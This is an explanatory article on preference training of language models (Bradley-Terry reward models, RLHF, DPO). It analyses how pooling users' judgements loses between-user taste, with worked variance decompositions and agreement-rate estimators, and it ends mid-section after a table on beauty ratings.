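# Between-user and within-user variance in preferences, and what a single preference-trained model loses

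## How models are trained on preferences, and why users are usually pooled

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour from human preferences. Developers show a person two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of response that people choose. People often disagree with one another (between-user variance), and one person may also choose differently when shown the same two responses again (within-user variance). Standard training fits a single model to all these choices without separating the two kinds of variance. How much this loses depends on the share of each, because a model that adapts to each user can serve stable differences between people but cannot predict when one person's choices will vary.

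Preference training happens after a model has learned to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this later stage into supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning deals largely with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. These have no set correct answer, so people can prefer different responses without being wrong.

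### From judgements to a reward model

Models are trained on judgements, each of which is one user's choice between two responses to the same prompt, on one occasion. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise judgements, so nine responses yield 36. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess what the customer wanted. Raters of this kind stand in for the eventual users.

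Judgements cover only the responses that somebody has compared, while a model in training keeps producing new ones. A reward model fills the gap. It is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, connects rewards to judgements:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

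Suppose one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the first response wins about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100, and a difference of 0 gives an even chance. Rewards of 12 and 11 would predict the same 73. As the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, pairwise data can reveal only differences between rewards.

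Training finds the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the data. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 for a judgement that favours the first and 1.31 for one that favours the second. The second judgement also has a larger effect on the rewards, because the model gave it a lower probability.

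*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the textbook account of why the weaker response sometimes wins. Each annotator has a fixed utility for each response, and random noise disturbs these utilities when the annotator compares them. On this account, every user u has a choice probability, p_u, which is the probability over repeated occasions that u prefers the first of two given responses. But the formula has no term for the person who judges, and developers apply it to a crowd as readily as to an individual. In a crowd, the 27 judgements in 100 that favour the weaker response may come from 27 people who would always choose it.

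### Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a marker of homework. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, writes responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm shifts probability towards responses with high scores. Left alone, the process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. They maximise

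(average reward) − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference model).

The reference model is normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probability distribution departs from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, then β = 1 yields odds of e to 1, or 73 to 27, in favor of the higher-reward response. At β = 0.1 the odds are e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

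Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, runs that solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z,

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and Z the rescaling factor. Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry formula then reads

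P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)]).

With DPO, developers can train the language model directly on the judgements, without fitting a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and starts from the same table of judgements as RLHF.

### Where the user drops out

That table usually has no column for the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write the raw record of a judgement as four items: the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response and the user. Ordinary training uses only the first three. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes this omission as dropping the annotator's index from the likelihood, and observes that the resulting fit to the average rater matches no individual. The usual justification, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*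 (2026) describes it, is the belief that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

What the model fits instead follows from a little algebra. Take one comparison and let f be the fraction of judgements that favour the first response. If the model predicts a probability q, its average loss is

−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives f/q = (1 − f)/(1 − q), which simplifies to q = f. With many randomly drawn users, f approaches the average of their choice probabilities p_u. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe this averaging as a key assumption of ordinary reward modelling and call it "akin to postulating a single user" who holds the average preference.

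A model that assumes a single user may be unable to reproduce the average preferences of a pool of users. Suppose half the users assign rewards of 8, 4 and 0 to responses a, b and c, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Averaged over users, a beats b with probability (0.98 + 0.50)/2 = 0.74, and b beats c equally often. To reproduce those figures, a single set of rewards needs a gap of 1.05 at each step. The gap between a and c is then 2.10, which implies that a beats c 89 per cent of the time, but the true average is 75 per cent. No single set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits all three averages, so the fitted rewards must compromise. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

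When several people have judged the same comparison, some developers also discard how closely the vote was split. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard practice reduces a split vote to a majority label, so 51 to 49 is treated the same as 100 to 0. "Soft" labels keep the proportion, but a Bradley-Terry model can still express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between rewards. For a 51 to 49 split, the gap is log(51/49), or 0.04, the same as it would be for two responses that everybody finds almost equally good.

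Barreto and colleagues use the same percentages in an example where 51 per cent of the people asking a subjective question prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart may always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49 per cent of users unhappy. Or it may give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. Under the second option, the chance that a random user gets the answer they don't prefer is 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or 49.98 per cent, slightly higher than the 49 per cent under the first. The penalty strength β determines which option the model is closer to. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, β = 1 reproduces the 51 to 49 split, while β = 0.01 turns the reward gap of 0.04 into odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the majority's answer.

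There are still sensible reasons to pool users. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons because of the cost, though they warned that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target where labellers disagree. Shirali and colleagues add that a deployed model often cannot observe what type of user it is serving, and that a common standard may be preferable to individual taste on matters of truth or safety.

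A reward model trained on some people's preferences can also predict other people's, at least when the two groups are similar. In a test on InstructGPT's data, reward models predicted the judgements of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6 per cent. The drop is small, but OpenAI had chosen its labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

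### One split, two populations

Barreto and colleagues describe the alternative as a change in the rules of a game. In the ordinary game, the player chooses one of two responses, and then a randomly drawn user judges it. The player therefore has a user-agnostic policy, one that answers a given prompt the same way whoever asks. In the altered game, the player sees the user before choosing, which permits a user-aware policy, one whose answer may depend on who asks.

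If p_u is the chance that user u prefers the first response, the best user-agnostic policy satisfies users at a rate equal to the larger of the average p_u and one minus that average. The best user-aware policy satisfies them at a rate equal to the average, across users, of the larger of p_u and 1 − p_u. This rate is never lower than the first. Whether it is higher depends on how p_u is distributed across users, which cannot be recovered from the pooled percentage, as three populations with the same even split show.

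| Population | Pooled share choosing the first response | Success of best user-agnostic policy | Success of best user-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps: half always choose the first response, half always the second | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two leanings: half choose the first response 70% of the time, half 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Everybody undecided: each person chooses either response half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

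Personalisation doubles the success rate in the divided population but does not raise it in the undecided one. Yet if each person judges only once, the data from the two populations look alike. A randomly chosen person votes for the first response with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ in the divided population, and also with probability ½ in the undecided one. Because each judgement comes from a new, independently drawn person, the judgements follow the same distribution in both cases, however many are collected.

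Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this in general and add a third possibility, that some people might have answered "neither" if the interface had let them. A forced choice turns their ties into votes. Anonymous single judgements determine the overall balance of opinion, but unless that balance is unanimous, they determine neither the amount of stable disagreement nor the amount of hidden indifference. Any test that uses such data to tell apart two populations with the same balance must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The practical response still depends on the explanation, and may be to average the noise away, personalise, or ask the user a further question. Asking the same person to make the same comparison again separates people with stable preferences from the undecided, because the former repeat their answer and the undecided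 do so only half the time.

Published agreement rates also don't separate differences between labellers from inconsistency within each labeller. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. Labellers with identical preferences would agree at about that rate if each independently picked the better response with probability 0.84, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Labellers who were perfectly consistent but split 84 to 16 on every comparison would too.

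To link one person's judgements across many prompts, Barreto and colleagues need only a non-identifying code for each rater. But public datasets are often unsuitable for comparing raters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets that would allow a comparison of annotators on the same items and had to exclude two well-known ones. PRISM, which gathers ratings of chatbot responses from about 1,500 people, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same responses. The version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined has aggregated scores with no annotator identities.

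## Splitting the variance of a reward into its parts

When a dataset records who made each judgement, developers can work out how much of the variation comes from differences between users. The tool for this is the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability. Let R be any number that varies from user to user and also from one measurement of a user to the next. Then

Var(R) = Var_u(E[R|u]) + E_u[Var(R|u)].

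E[R|u] is user u's average, so Var_u(E[R|u]) measures how much users' averages differ. Var(R|u) is the variance of R around user u's average, and E_u averages that variance over all users.

To prove it, write m_u for E[R|u]. For each user, the average of R² is Var(R|u) + m_u². Averaging over users gives

E[R²] = E_u[Var(R|u)] + E_u[m_u²].

Now subtract the square of the overall average, (E_u[m_u])², from both sides. The left side becomes Var(R), and E_u[m_u²] becomes Var_u(m_u).

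The identity is exact, but when R is a raw score, the between-user variance doesn't measure how much users disagree about which response is better. Suppose one user scores a formal response 9 out of 10 and a casual one 7, while another user gives them 5 and 3. Their averages are 8 and 4, so the between-user variance is 4, although both prefer the formal response by the same margin. If one user instead gives the formal response 8 and the casual one 4, and the other gives them 4 and 8, both average 6 and the between-user variance is zero, although they prefer different responses.

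Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a measure of this kind in *From Correctness to Preference*, which studies assistants that plan for individual users. They define heterogeneity as the average squared distance between each user's mean personal reward and the mean for all users. If all users score the same responses, this measure is 4 for the pair who agree and 0 for the pair who disagree. It suits their analysis of the error from using one shared average reward in training, but it is a poor guide to whether users want different responses.

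### Five parts of a score

A fuller model for the responses to one prompt is

score = overall mean + leniency of u + quality of y + user-by-response interaction + occasion noise.

The score that user u gives response y is S = μ + a_u + q_y + g_uy + e, where μ is the overall average score. Leniency, a_u, is user u's tendency to score everything high or low. Quality, q_y, is how far users in general score response y above or below the average response. The interaction, g_uy, is how much more or less u consistently likes y than u's leniency and y's quality would predict. The noise, e, is whatever changes when the same user scores the same response again. Leniency averages zero over users, and quality averages zero over responses. The interaction averages zero over responses for each user and over users for each response, so it contains no leniency or quality.

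Recommender systems have long used much the same breakdown. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) estimate how a critical viewer named Joe would rate the film *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less than other people, which makes 3.9. The interaction covers anything about *Titanic* that particularly suits or annoys Joe. Koren and colleagues note that much of the variation in ratings comes from the user and item effects rather than the interaction.

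If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the score. The law of total variance splits this sum into a between-user term and a within-user term. A user's average over all responses and occasions is μ + a_u, so the between-user term contains only leniency, and the within-user term contains quality, interaction and noise. A developer who reads the within-user term as inconsistency will therefore count stable personal taste as inconsistency.

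To choose a response for user u, a developer wants the y with the highest expected score, μ + a_u + q_y + g_uy. The noise is left out because it averages zero. The mean μ and the user's leniency a_u are the same for every y, so the choice depends only on the quality q_y and the interaction g_uy. Without the interaction, the response with the highest quality would be best for everybody. The interaction can make different responses best for different users, but only if it is large enough. If one response leads by 2 points in quality and no user's taste shifts the gap by more than 1, everybody still prefers that response.

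Medical statisticians make the same distinction. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) discusses trials that give each patient each of two treatments several times. Some patients have higher blood pressure than others, which is a "main effect" of the patient and corresponds to leniency. Some patients might respond better to beta-blockers and others to ACE inhibitors, which is an interaction. Knowing that a patient's blood pressure usually runs high does not help a doctor choose between the two drugs.

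Whether the interaction counts as signal or as error depends on the purpose. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies generalizability theory to simulated ratings by language models. The theory comes from educational testing and attributes the variance of scores to its sources. Kishore separates components that reorder the responses from components that shift all scores up or down, and leaves the shifts out of the error when the scores are used only for ranking. Repeated scores from a single model, with a single wording of the instructions, had a median consistency of 0.93. When Kishore also counted disagreements with other models and wordings as error, the reliability of a single score was 0.74. Repetition had not exposed those disagreements, because a rater's peculiar preferences recur every time. Such preferences are unwanted in a test of language ability,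 but a developer who is personalising a model wants to measure them.

### A worked example

Suppose three users score three responses to the same prompt on two occasions. Each cell gives the scores from the first and second occasions.

| User | Formal | Casual | Brief | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 10 | 7, 5 | 5, 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 5, 3 | 4, 6 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4, 6 | 5, 3 | 4, 2 | 4 |
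| Response's average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5, so leniency is +2 for Ana and −1 for each of the other two users. The quality of the formal, casual and brief responses is +1, 0 and −1. From these figures, Ana should average 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 on the formal response. Ana's actual average is 9, so the interaction is +1. The same calculation gives interactions of −1 for Ana on the casual response, −1 for Ben on the formal response and +1 for Ben on the casual one. The other five interactions are zero. Each score is one point above or below that user's average for that response, and that difference is the noise.

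| Part | Variance | Share of total | Term of the raw-score split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.00 | 49% | Between users |
| Quality | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 | 16% | Within users |
| Interaction | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 0.44 | 11% | Within users |
| Noise | 1.00 | 24% | Within users |
| Total | 4.11 | 100% | |

Nearly half the variance in raw scores lies between users, and none of it helps anyone choose a response. Ben and Chloe are equally strict, but Ben's average score is highest for the casual response and Chloe's is highest for the formal one. Ana scores everything more generously than Chloe but wants the same response. The interaction accounts for these differences in taste, and it makes up only 11 per cent of the variance.

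Subtracting one response's score from the other's removes leniency. Averaged over the two occasions, Ana scores the formal response 3 points above the casual one, Chloe scores it 1 point above, and Ben scores it 1 point below. The between-user variance of this gap is 2.67. On each occasion, each user's gap is 2 points from that user's average, so the within-user variance is 4. The between-user share is 2.67/6.67, or 40 per cent, and comes entirely from differences in taste.

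The second occasion is needed to distinguish an interaction from noise, because a single score per user and response combines the two. On the first occasion Ben scored the formal response highest and Chloe scored the casual one highest, so a developer with only those scores would have given each of them the wrong response. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) cannot separate interactions from noise either, since its design yields one observation for each combination of conditions. In Kishore's simulated data, three people score each response once, and a single variance of 0.391 covers both their interactions with the responses and their noise. Araujo and colleagues show the same thing by counting degrees of freedom, the independent pieces of information left for estimating noise. If n patients go through k cycles, with both treatments in each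 cycle, n(k − 1) degrees of freedom remain once the analysis allows for an interaction, so none remain with one cycle.

Noise here means any change between occasions, and some of these changes are not entirely random. A user in a good mood may score everything a point higher that day. This adds noise to the scores, but the shift cancels when the user compares two responses on the same day. Lasting changes in taste do not cancel. Koren and colleagues describe a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later, and they let each user's tastes vary with time. In a model with fixed interactions, such a change would be part of the noise.

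### Choices between two responses

Most preference data consist of choices, not scores. Take one fixed comparison, and let Z be 1 when a user prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. User u's average is the choice probability p_u. Because Z² equals Z, the variance for that user is p_u − p_u², or p_u(1 − p_u). The law of total variance becomes

Var(Z) = Var_u(p_u) + E_u[p_u(1 − p_u)].

In this formula, Var_u(p_u) is the between-user variance, and the other term is the within-user variance. The within-user variance is zero for a user who always makes the same choice, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for one who picks each response half the time. Leniency doesn't affect either term, because a user who scores everything highly still has to pick one response.

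If p̄ is the average of p_u, then Var_u(p_u) = E_u[p_u²] − p̄², and E_u[p_u(1 − p_u)] = p̄ − E_u[p_u²]. Their sum is p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄). The pooled percentage therefore determines the total variance, but not how much of it is between users and how much is within them.

The four example populations are each made of two equal halves. If the halves have choice probabilities a and b, each probability is |a − b|/2 from the average, so the between-user variance is ((a − b)/2)². In population D, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the between-user variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and the within-user variance is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7)/2 = 0.15.

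| Population | p_u in each half | Pooled share choosing the first response | Between-user variance | Within-user variance | Between-user share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 64% |
| C | 1.0 and 0.5 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 33% |
| D | 0.9 and 0.3 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 37.5% |

C and D have similar shares, but personalisation helps in D and not in C. In D, half the users lean towards the second response. In C, half always choose the first response and the others have no preference, so the between-user variance comes only from differences in how strongly people prefer the first response.

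The between-user share is also called the intraclass correlation, because it equals the correlation between two judgements of the same comparison by the same user. If a user's judgements Z₁ and Z₂ are independent given p_u, the average of Z₁Z₂ is E_u[p_u²], and subtracting p̄² gives a covariance of Var_u(p_u). Dividing this covariance by the total variance gives the share. In population B, two judgements of the same comparison by the same user have a correlation of 0.64.

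These formulas apply to one comparison at a time. Suppose a developer shows the responses in random order and calculates, over thousands of comparisons, how often each user picks the one shown first. Even users with opposite tastes will pick it about 50 per cent of the time, apart from any habit of favouring the first position. The between-user variance of this percentage therefore measures how much users differ in that habit, much as the between-user variance of raw scores measures how much they differ in leniency.

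The between-user share also depends on which responses the developer compares. Suppose p_u is the sigmoid of the gap between user u's rewards for the two responses, and taste raises that gap by 2 for half the users and lowers it by 2 for the rest. If the responses are equally good in general, the choice probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the between-user share is 58 per cent. If the first response leads by 4 in quality, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.88, and the share falls to 6 per cent. The users' tastes haven't changed, but almost everybody now chooses the better response. A dataset that mostly compares good responses with poor ones will therefore show little between-user variance, even if its users have very different tastes.

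### Variance between groups and inside them

When users belong to groups, such as professions or countries, between-user variance splits again. Applying the law of total variance to the choice probabilities themselves gives

Var_u(p_u) = Var_g(p̄_g) + E_g[Var(p_u|g)],

where p̄_g is the average choice probability in group g. Var_g(p̄_g) is the variance between groups, and E_g[Var(p_u|g)] is the variance between users inside a group, averaged over groups.

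Suppose half the users are specialists and half are beginners. Half the specialists have a choice probability of 0.9 and half have 0.7. Half the beginners have 0.5 and half have 0.1. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.3, so the variance between groups is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variances inside the groups are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. The between-user variance is the sum of 0.0625 and 0.025, which is 0.0875, and the within-user variance is 0.16. A model given only each user's group can account for 0.0625 of the 0.0875, or 71 per cent of the stable differences between users.

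Other groupings may capture much less. If both camps in population B are equally common among older and younger people, each age group averages 0.5. All of the between-user variance of 0.16 then lies within the age groups, so a model that adapts only to age captures none of it.

Zhang and colleagues define the corresponding quantity for average rewards as the mean squared distance between each user and the average of a group of similar users. They call a grouping effective if this is no larger than the heterogeneity of the whole population. When every user belongs to exactly one group, any grouping meets this test, even a random one, because the two figures differ by the variance between groups, which cannot be negative. Zhang and colleagues also define the ratio of the two, which is more informative because it is close to 1 for large random groups and close to 0 when the members of each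 group have nearly the same average. For the specialists and beginners above, the equivalent ratio is 0.025/0.0875, or 0.29. With average rewards, though, leniency can still distort the ratio, because grouping generous scorers together would lower it even if they agreed about nothing else.

### Rewards built from features

A separate interaction for every user and response is of no use for a response that nobody has judged. Feature-based models describe each response by a list of numbers, φ(y), and each user by a list of weights, w_u. The reward is

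r_u(y) = w_u · φ(y),

which means multiplying each feature by the user's weight for it and adding up the results. One feature might measure how formal a response is, with a positive weight for users who like formality and a negative one for users who dislike it. Barreto and colleagues use this form, and so do Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Both teams learn the features from judgements, so users never have to explain their tastes.

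The reward w_u · φ(y) is the sum of the score model's four stable parts. Let w̄ be the average weights over users and φ̄ the average features over the responses to a prompt. The overall mean is w̄ · φ̄, user u's leniency is (w_u − w̄) · φ̄, and the quality of response y is w̄ · (φ(y) − φ̄). The interaction is (w_u − w̄) · (φ(y) − φ̄), so it is nonzero only when the user's weights and the response's features both differ from their averages.

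For a comparison, only the difference in features matters. Write d = φ(y) − φ(y′), so that user u's reward difference is w_u · d. The average over users is w̄ · d, and user u departs from it by (w_u − w̄) · d. Squaring that departure and averaging over users gives

Var_u(w_u · d) = E_u[dᵀ(w_u − w̄)(w_u − w̄)ᵀd] = dᵀΩd.

Ω is the covariance matrix of the weights, and the formula multiplies it on both sides by the feature difference d. With two features, the result is d₁²Ω₁₁ + 2d₁d₂Ω₁₂ + d₂²Ω₂₂.

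Economists and transport researchers use the same structure to study how people choose between options such as a bus and a car. In *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models*, Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2020) explain that the diagonal entries of the matrix show how much people's weights for each feature vary, and the off-diagonal entries show which tastes go together. Suppose the weights for detail and for warmth each have variance 1, and people who like detail tend to dislike warmth, with a covariance of −0.5. If one response is a unit more detailed and a unit warmer than the other, the between-user variance of the reward difference is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it is a unit more detailed and a unit colder, the variance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The variance is larger in the second comparison because the two differences tend to please the same people and annoy the same people.

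A model that ignored the covariance would give 2 in both cases. Aboutaleb and colleagues say that researchers usually either estimate the whole covariance matrix or set every off-diagonal entry to zero, and conclude that nobody can know which restrictions are right without testing them. The whole matrix is hard to estimate because with K features it has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 528 for 32 features.

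These choice models also add random noise to each option's value. In the standard version, the difference between two noise terms has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The between-user share of the variance in the noisy reward difference is 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23 per cent, for the response that is more detailed and warmer, and 3/(3 + 3.29), or 48 per cent, for the one that is more detailed and colder.

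Not all the variance in the weights reflects different tastes. A user whose weights are all twice as large as another's ranks every response in the same order but chooses more consistently, as in population C. When the model learns its own features, many combinations of features and weights produce the same rewards, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. For example, doubling a feature and halving every user's weight for it changes no reward but cuts the variance of that weight to a quarter. The variance of a single weight therefore means little in such a model, whereas dᵀΩd stays the same under any such change.

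Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users. Each user had a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) for each of 13 features, and p was the probability of a like. The average weight is 2p − 1 and its variance across users is 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the average is 0 and the variance is 1, so no response is better than another on average across users, and users differ as much as possible. At p = 0.9 the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.36. Users always chose the response with the higher reward, so their within-user variance was zero. A single shared reward model predicted new users' choices less accurately as p approached 0.5, while a feature-based model with at least 32 learned features lost almost no accuracy.

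The features have to measure what users disagree about. If users differ over humour and no feature measures it, dᵀΩd leaves that disagreement out. Barreto and colleagues also took the features of a reward model trained without distinguishing users and fitted new weights to ten judgements from each new user. The new weights predicted those users' choices about as well as the shared model did without adaptation. When the features were learned from data that identified the raters, ten judgements were enough to predict about 70 per cent of choices.

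## Estimating the split from real judgements

The examples so far assumed that each user's choice probability was known, but a developer sees only real users' choices. To tell stable taste from noise on a given comparison, the developer needs at least two judgements of it by the same user, as the divided and undecided populations showed.

The alternative is to make an assumption about how tastes carry over between comparisons. If a user picks the shorter response in 18 of 20 different comparisons, a model with a feature for length can treat this as a stable taste for brevity, even though the user never saw the same pair twice. The estimate then depends on the features, and the model treats any taste that no feature measures as noise. Even with this approach, pairwise choices can contain too little information. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues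 that pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden types of annotator in a population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A ranking of three responses gives three pairwise choices by the same person, but still from only one occasion.

### Two agreement rates

Suppose user u judges one comparison twice, and the two judgements are independent given p_u. They match if both favour the first response or both favour the second, which happens with probability

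p_u² + (1 − p_u)² = 1 − 2p_u(1 − p_u).

The average over users is the repeat agreement, a = 1 − 2E_u[p_u(1 − p_u)]. The expectation in this formula is the within-user variance, so

within-user variance = (1 − a)/2.

Now take two different users, u and v, at random. Their judgements match with probability p_u p_v + (1 − p_u)(1 − p_v). Because the users are independent draws, the average of p_u p_v is p̄², and the agreement between different users is

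b = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄).

Here p̄(1 − p̄) is the total variance, which therefore equals (1 − b)/2. Subtracting the within-user variance leaves

between-user variance = (1 − b)/2 − (1 − a)/2 = (a − b)/2,

and dividing by the total gives

between-user share = (a − b)/(1 − b).

In population B, where half the users have a choice probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, a is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and b is 0.5. The formulas give a within-user variance of 0.09, a between-user variance of 0.16 and a share of 0.32/0.5 = 0.64, matching the earlier values.

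Unless the same people judge the same comparison more than once, a developer knows only how often different people agree. InstructGPT's training labellers, for example, agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. That implies a total variance of (1 − 0.726)/2, or 0.137, but the between-user share of that variance could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

To apply the formulas to a set of comparisons, the developer first averages a and b across the set. The share is then the average between-user variance divided by the average total variance. Neither rate depends on which response counts as the first, so opposite tastes do not cancel out.

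*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want chatbots to use what they remember about them, includes a small test of this kind. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, with their earlier choices hidden. Over 75 comparisons they preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time, which would make the within-user variance 0.16. This estimate is rough because participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be moves to a tie rather than reversals. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the agreement rate would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points either way. If different users agreed 60 per cent of the time, the between-user share of the variance would be 20 per cent, with a margin of error stretching from below zero to 46 per cent.

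The researchers in that study tested their models only on the "much better" judgements because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent. That is sensible for a test set, but a measurement of the split should include both kinds, since discarding weak preferences also discards much of the within-user variance.

Repeat agreement is too high when people remember what they chose and simply choose it again. If a fraction m of the repeats are answers from memory, the observed rate is m + (1 − m)a, while b stays the same. Substituting this into the formula for the share gives

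observed share = m + (1 − m) × true share.

If users remember a quarter of their answers, the estimated share in population B rises from 64 to 73 per cent. In a population where everybody is undecided, it rises from zero to 25 per cent, and the developer wrongly concludes that some tastes are stable. A longer gap between the two judgements reduces this error but gives tastes more time to change, which lowers *a*.

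### Models with crossed random effects

Agreement rates work best when every user judges every comparison. Mixed-effects models handle missing judgements better and work with scores as well as choices. Each user has a random effect, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance the model estimates. User and item effects are crossed when each user judges many items and many users judge each item.

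For scores, the random effects are the leniency, quality and interaction terms of the five-part model. For choices, a common form is

logit P(Z = 1) = β₀ + c_i + v_u + g_ui,

where logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, c_i is the effect of comparison i, v_u is the effect of user u and g_ui is their interaction. As with scores, separating g_ui from noise takes repeats. Within one comparison c_i is the same for everybody, so the between-user share on the logistic scale is

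(σ_v² + σ_g²)/(σ_v² + σ_g² + π²/3).

As before, π²/3, or about 3.29, is the variance of the noise.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fits a model like this without the interaction. Seven student annotators each answered six questions about 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a language model trained to reason at length and the other from one without that training. The pairs covered three match-ups between language models, and each question was fitted separately for each match-up, giving 18 fits of 140 judgements each. The variance between annotators exceeded the variance between pairs in 12 of the 18 fits.

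The meaning of v_u depends on how Z is defined. Here Z was 1 when the annotator chose the reasoning model's story, so v_u measures an annotator's taste for that model's writing. One annotator chose the reasoning model's story 80 per cent of the time and another 36.7 per cent.

For overall preference between GPT-5, at its automatic reasoning setting, and GPT-4o, the variance between annotators was 0.49. The between-user share is 0.49/(0.49 + 3.29), or 13 per cent. This covers only each annotator's general lean towards one model. A taste for particular stories would be part of g_ui, which the statistical model leaves out. The paper attributes the annotators' low agreement to real differences in taste, citing their steady pace, their high confidence, and results that changed little when any one annotator was left out. But no annotator judged a pair twice, so some of the disagreement could still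 be inconsistency.

Including a user effect also gives a more realistic margin of error. GPT-5 won 60 per cent of the 140 overall judgements. Treating these as 140 independent votes would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 52 to 68 per cent. The mixed-effects model gives 43 to 78 per cent, because 20 votes from one person provide less information than 20 votes from 20 people.

The between-user share of variance on the logistic scale differs from the share calculated from agreement rates, which applies to the choices themselves. If users' log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.49, the share is 13 per cent on the logistic scale but about 10 per cent for choices. In population B, the share is instead higher for choices, at 64 per cent compared with 59 per cent on the logistic scale. Shares from two studies can be compared fairly only if both use the same scale.

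### Faces, objects and random patterns

Psychologists at Princeton University tested crossed random-effects models on ratings whose properties they largely knew in advance. They recruited 124 people online and asked each to rate the beauty of 50 images from 1 to 7. Forty people saw faces, 40 saw computer-generated objects, and 44 saw grids of randomly coloured squares. Each person rated their images twice, in successive blocks.

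| Images | Correlation between one person's two sets of ratings | Average correlation between different people | Effects with substantial variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | Rater, image and interaction |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.003 | Rater and interaction |
| Random patterns | 0.07 | −0.002 | Rater |

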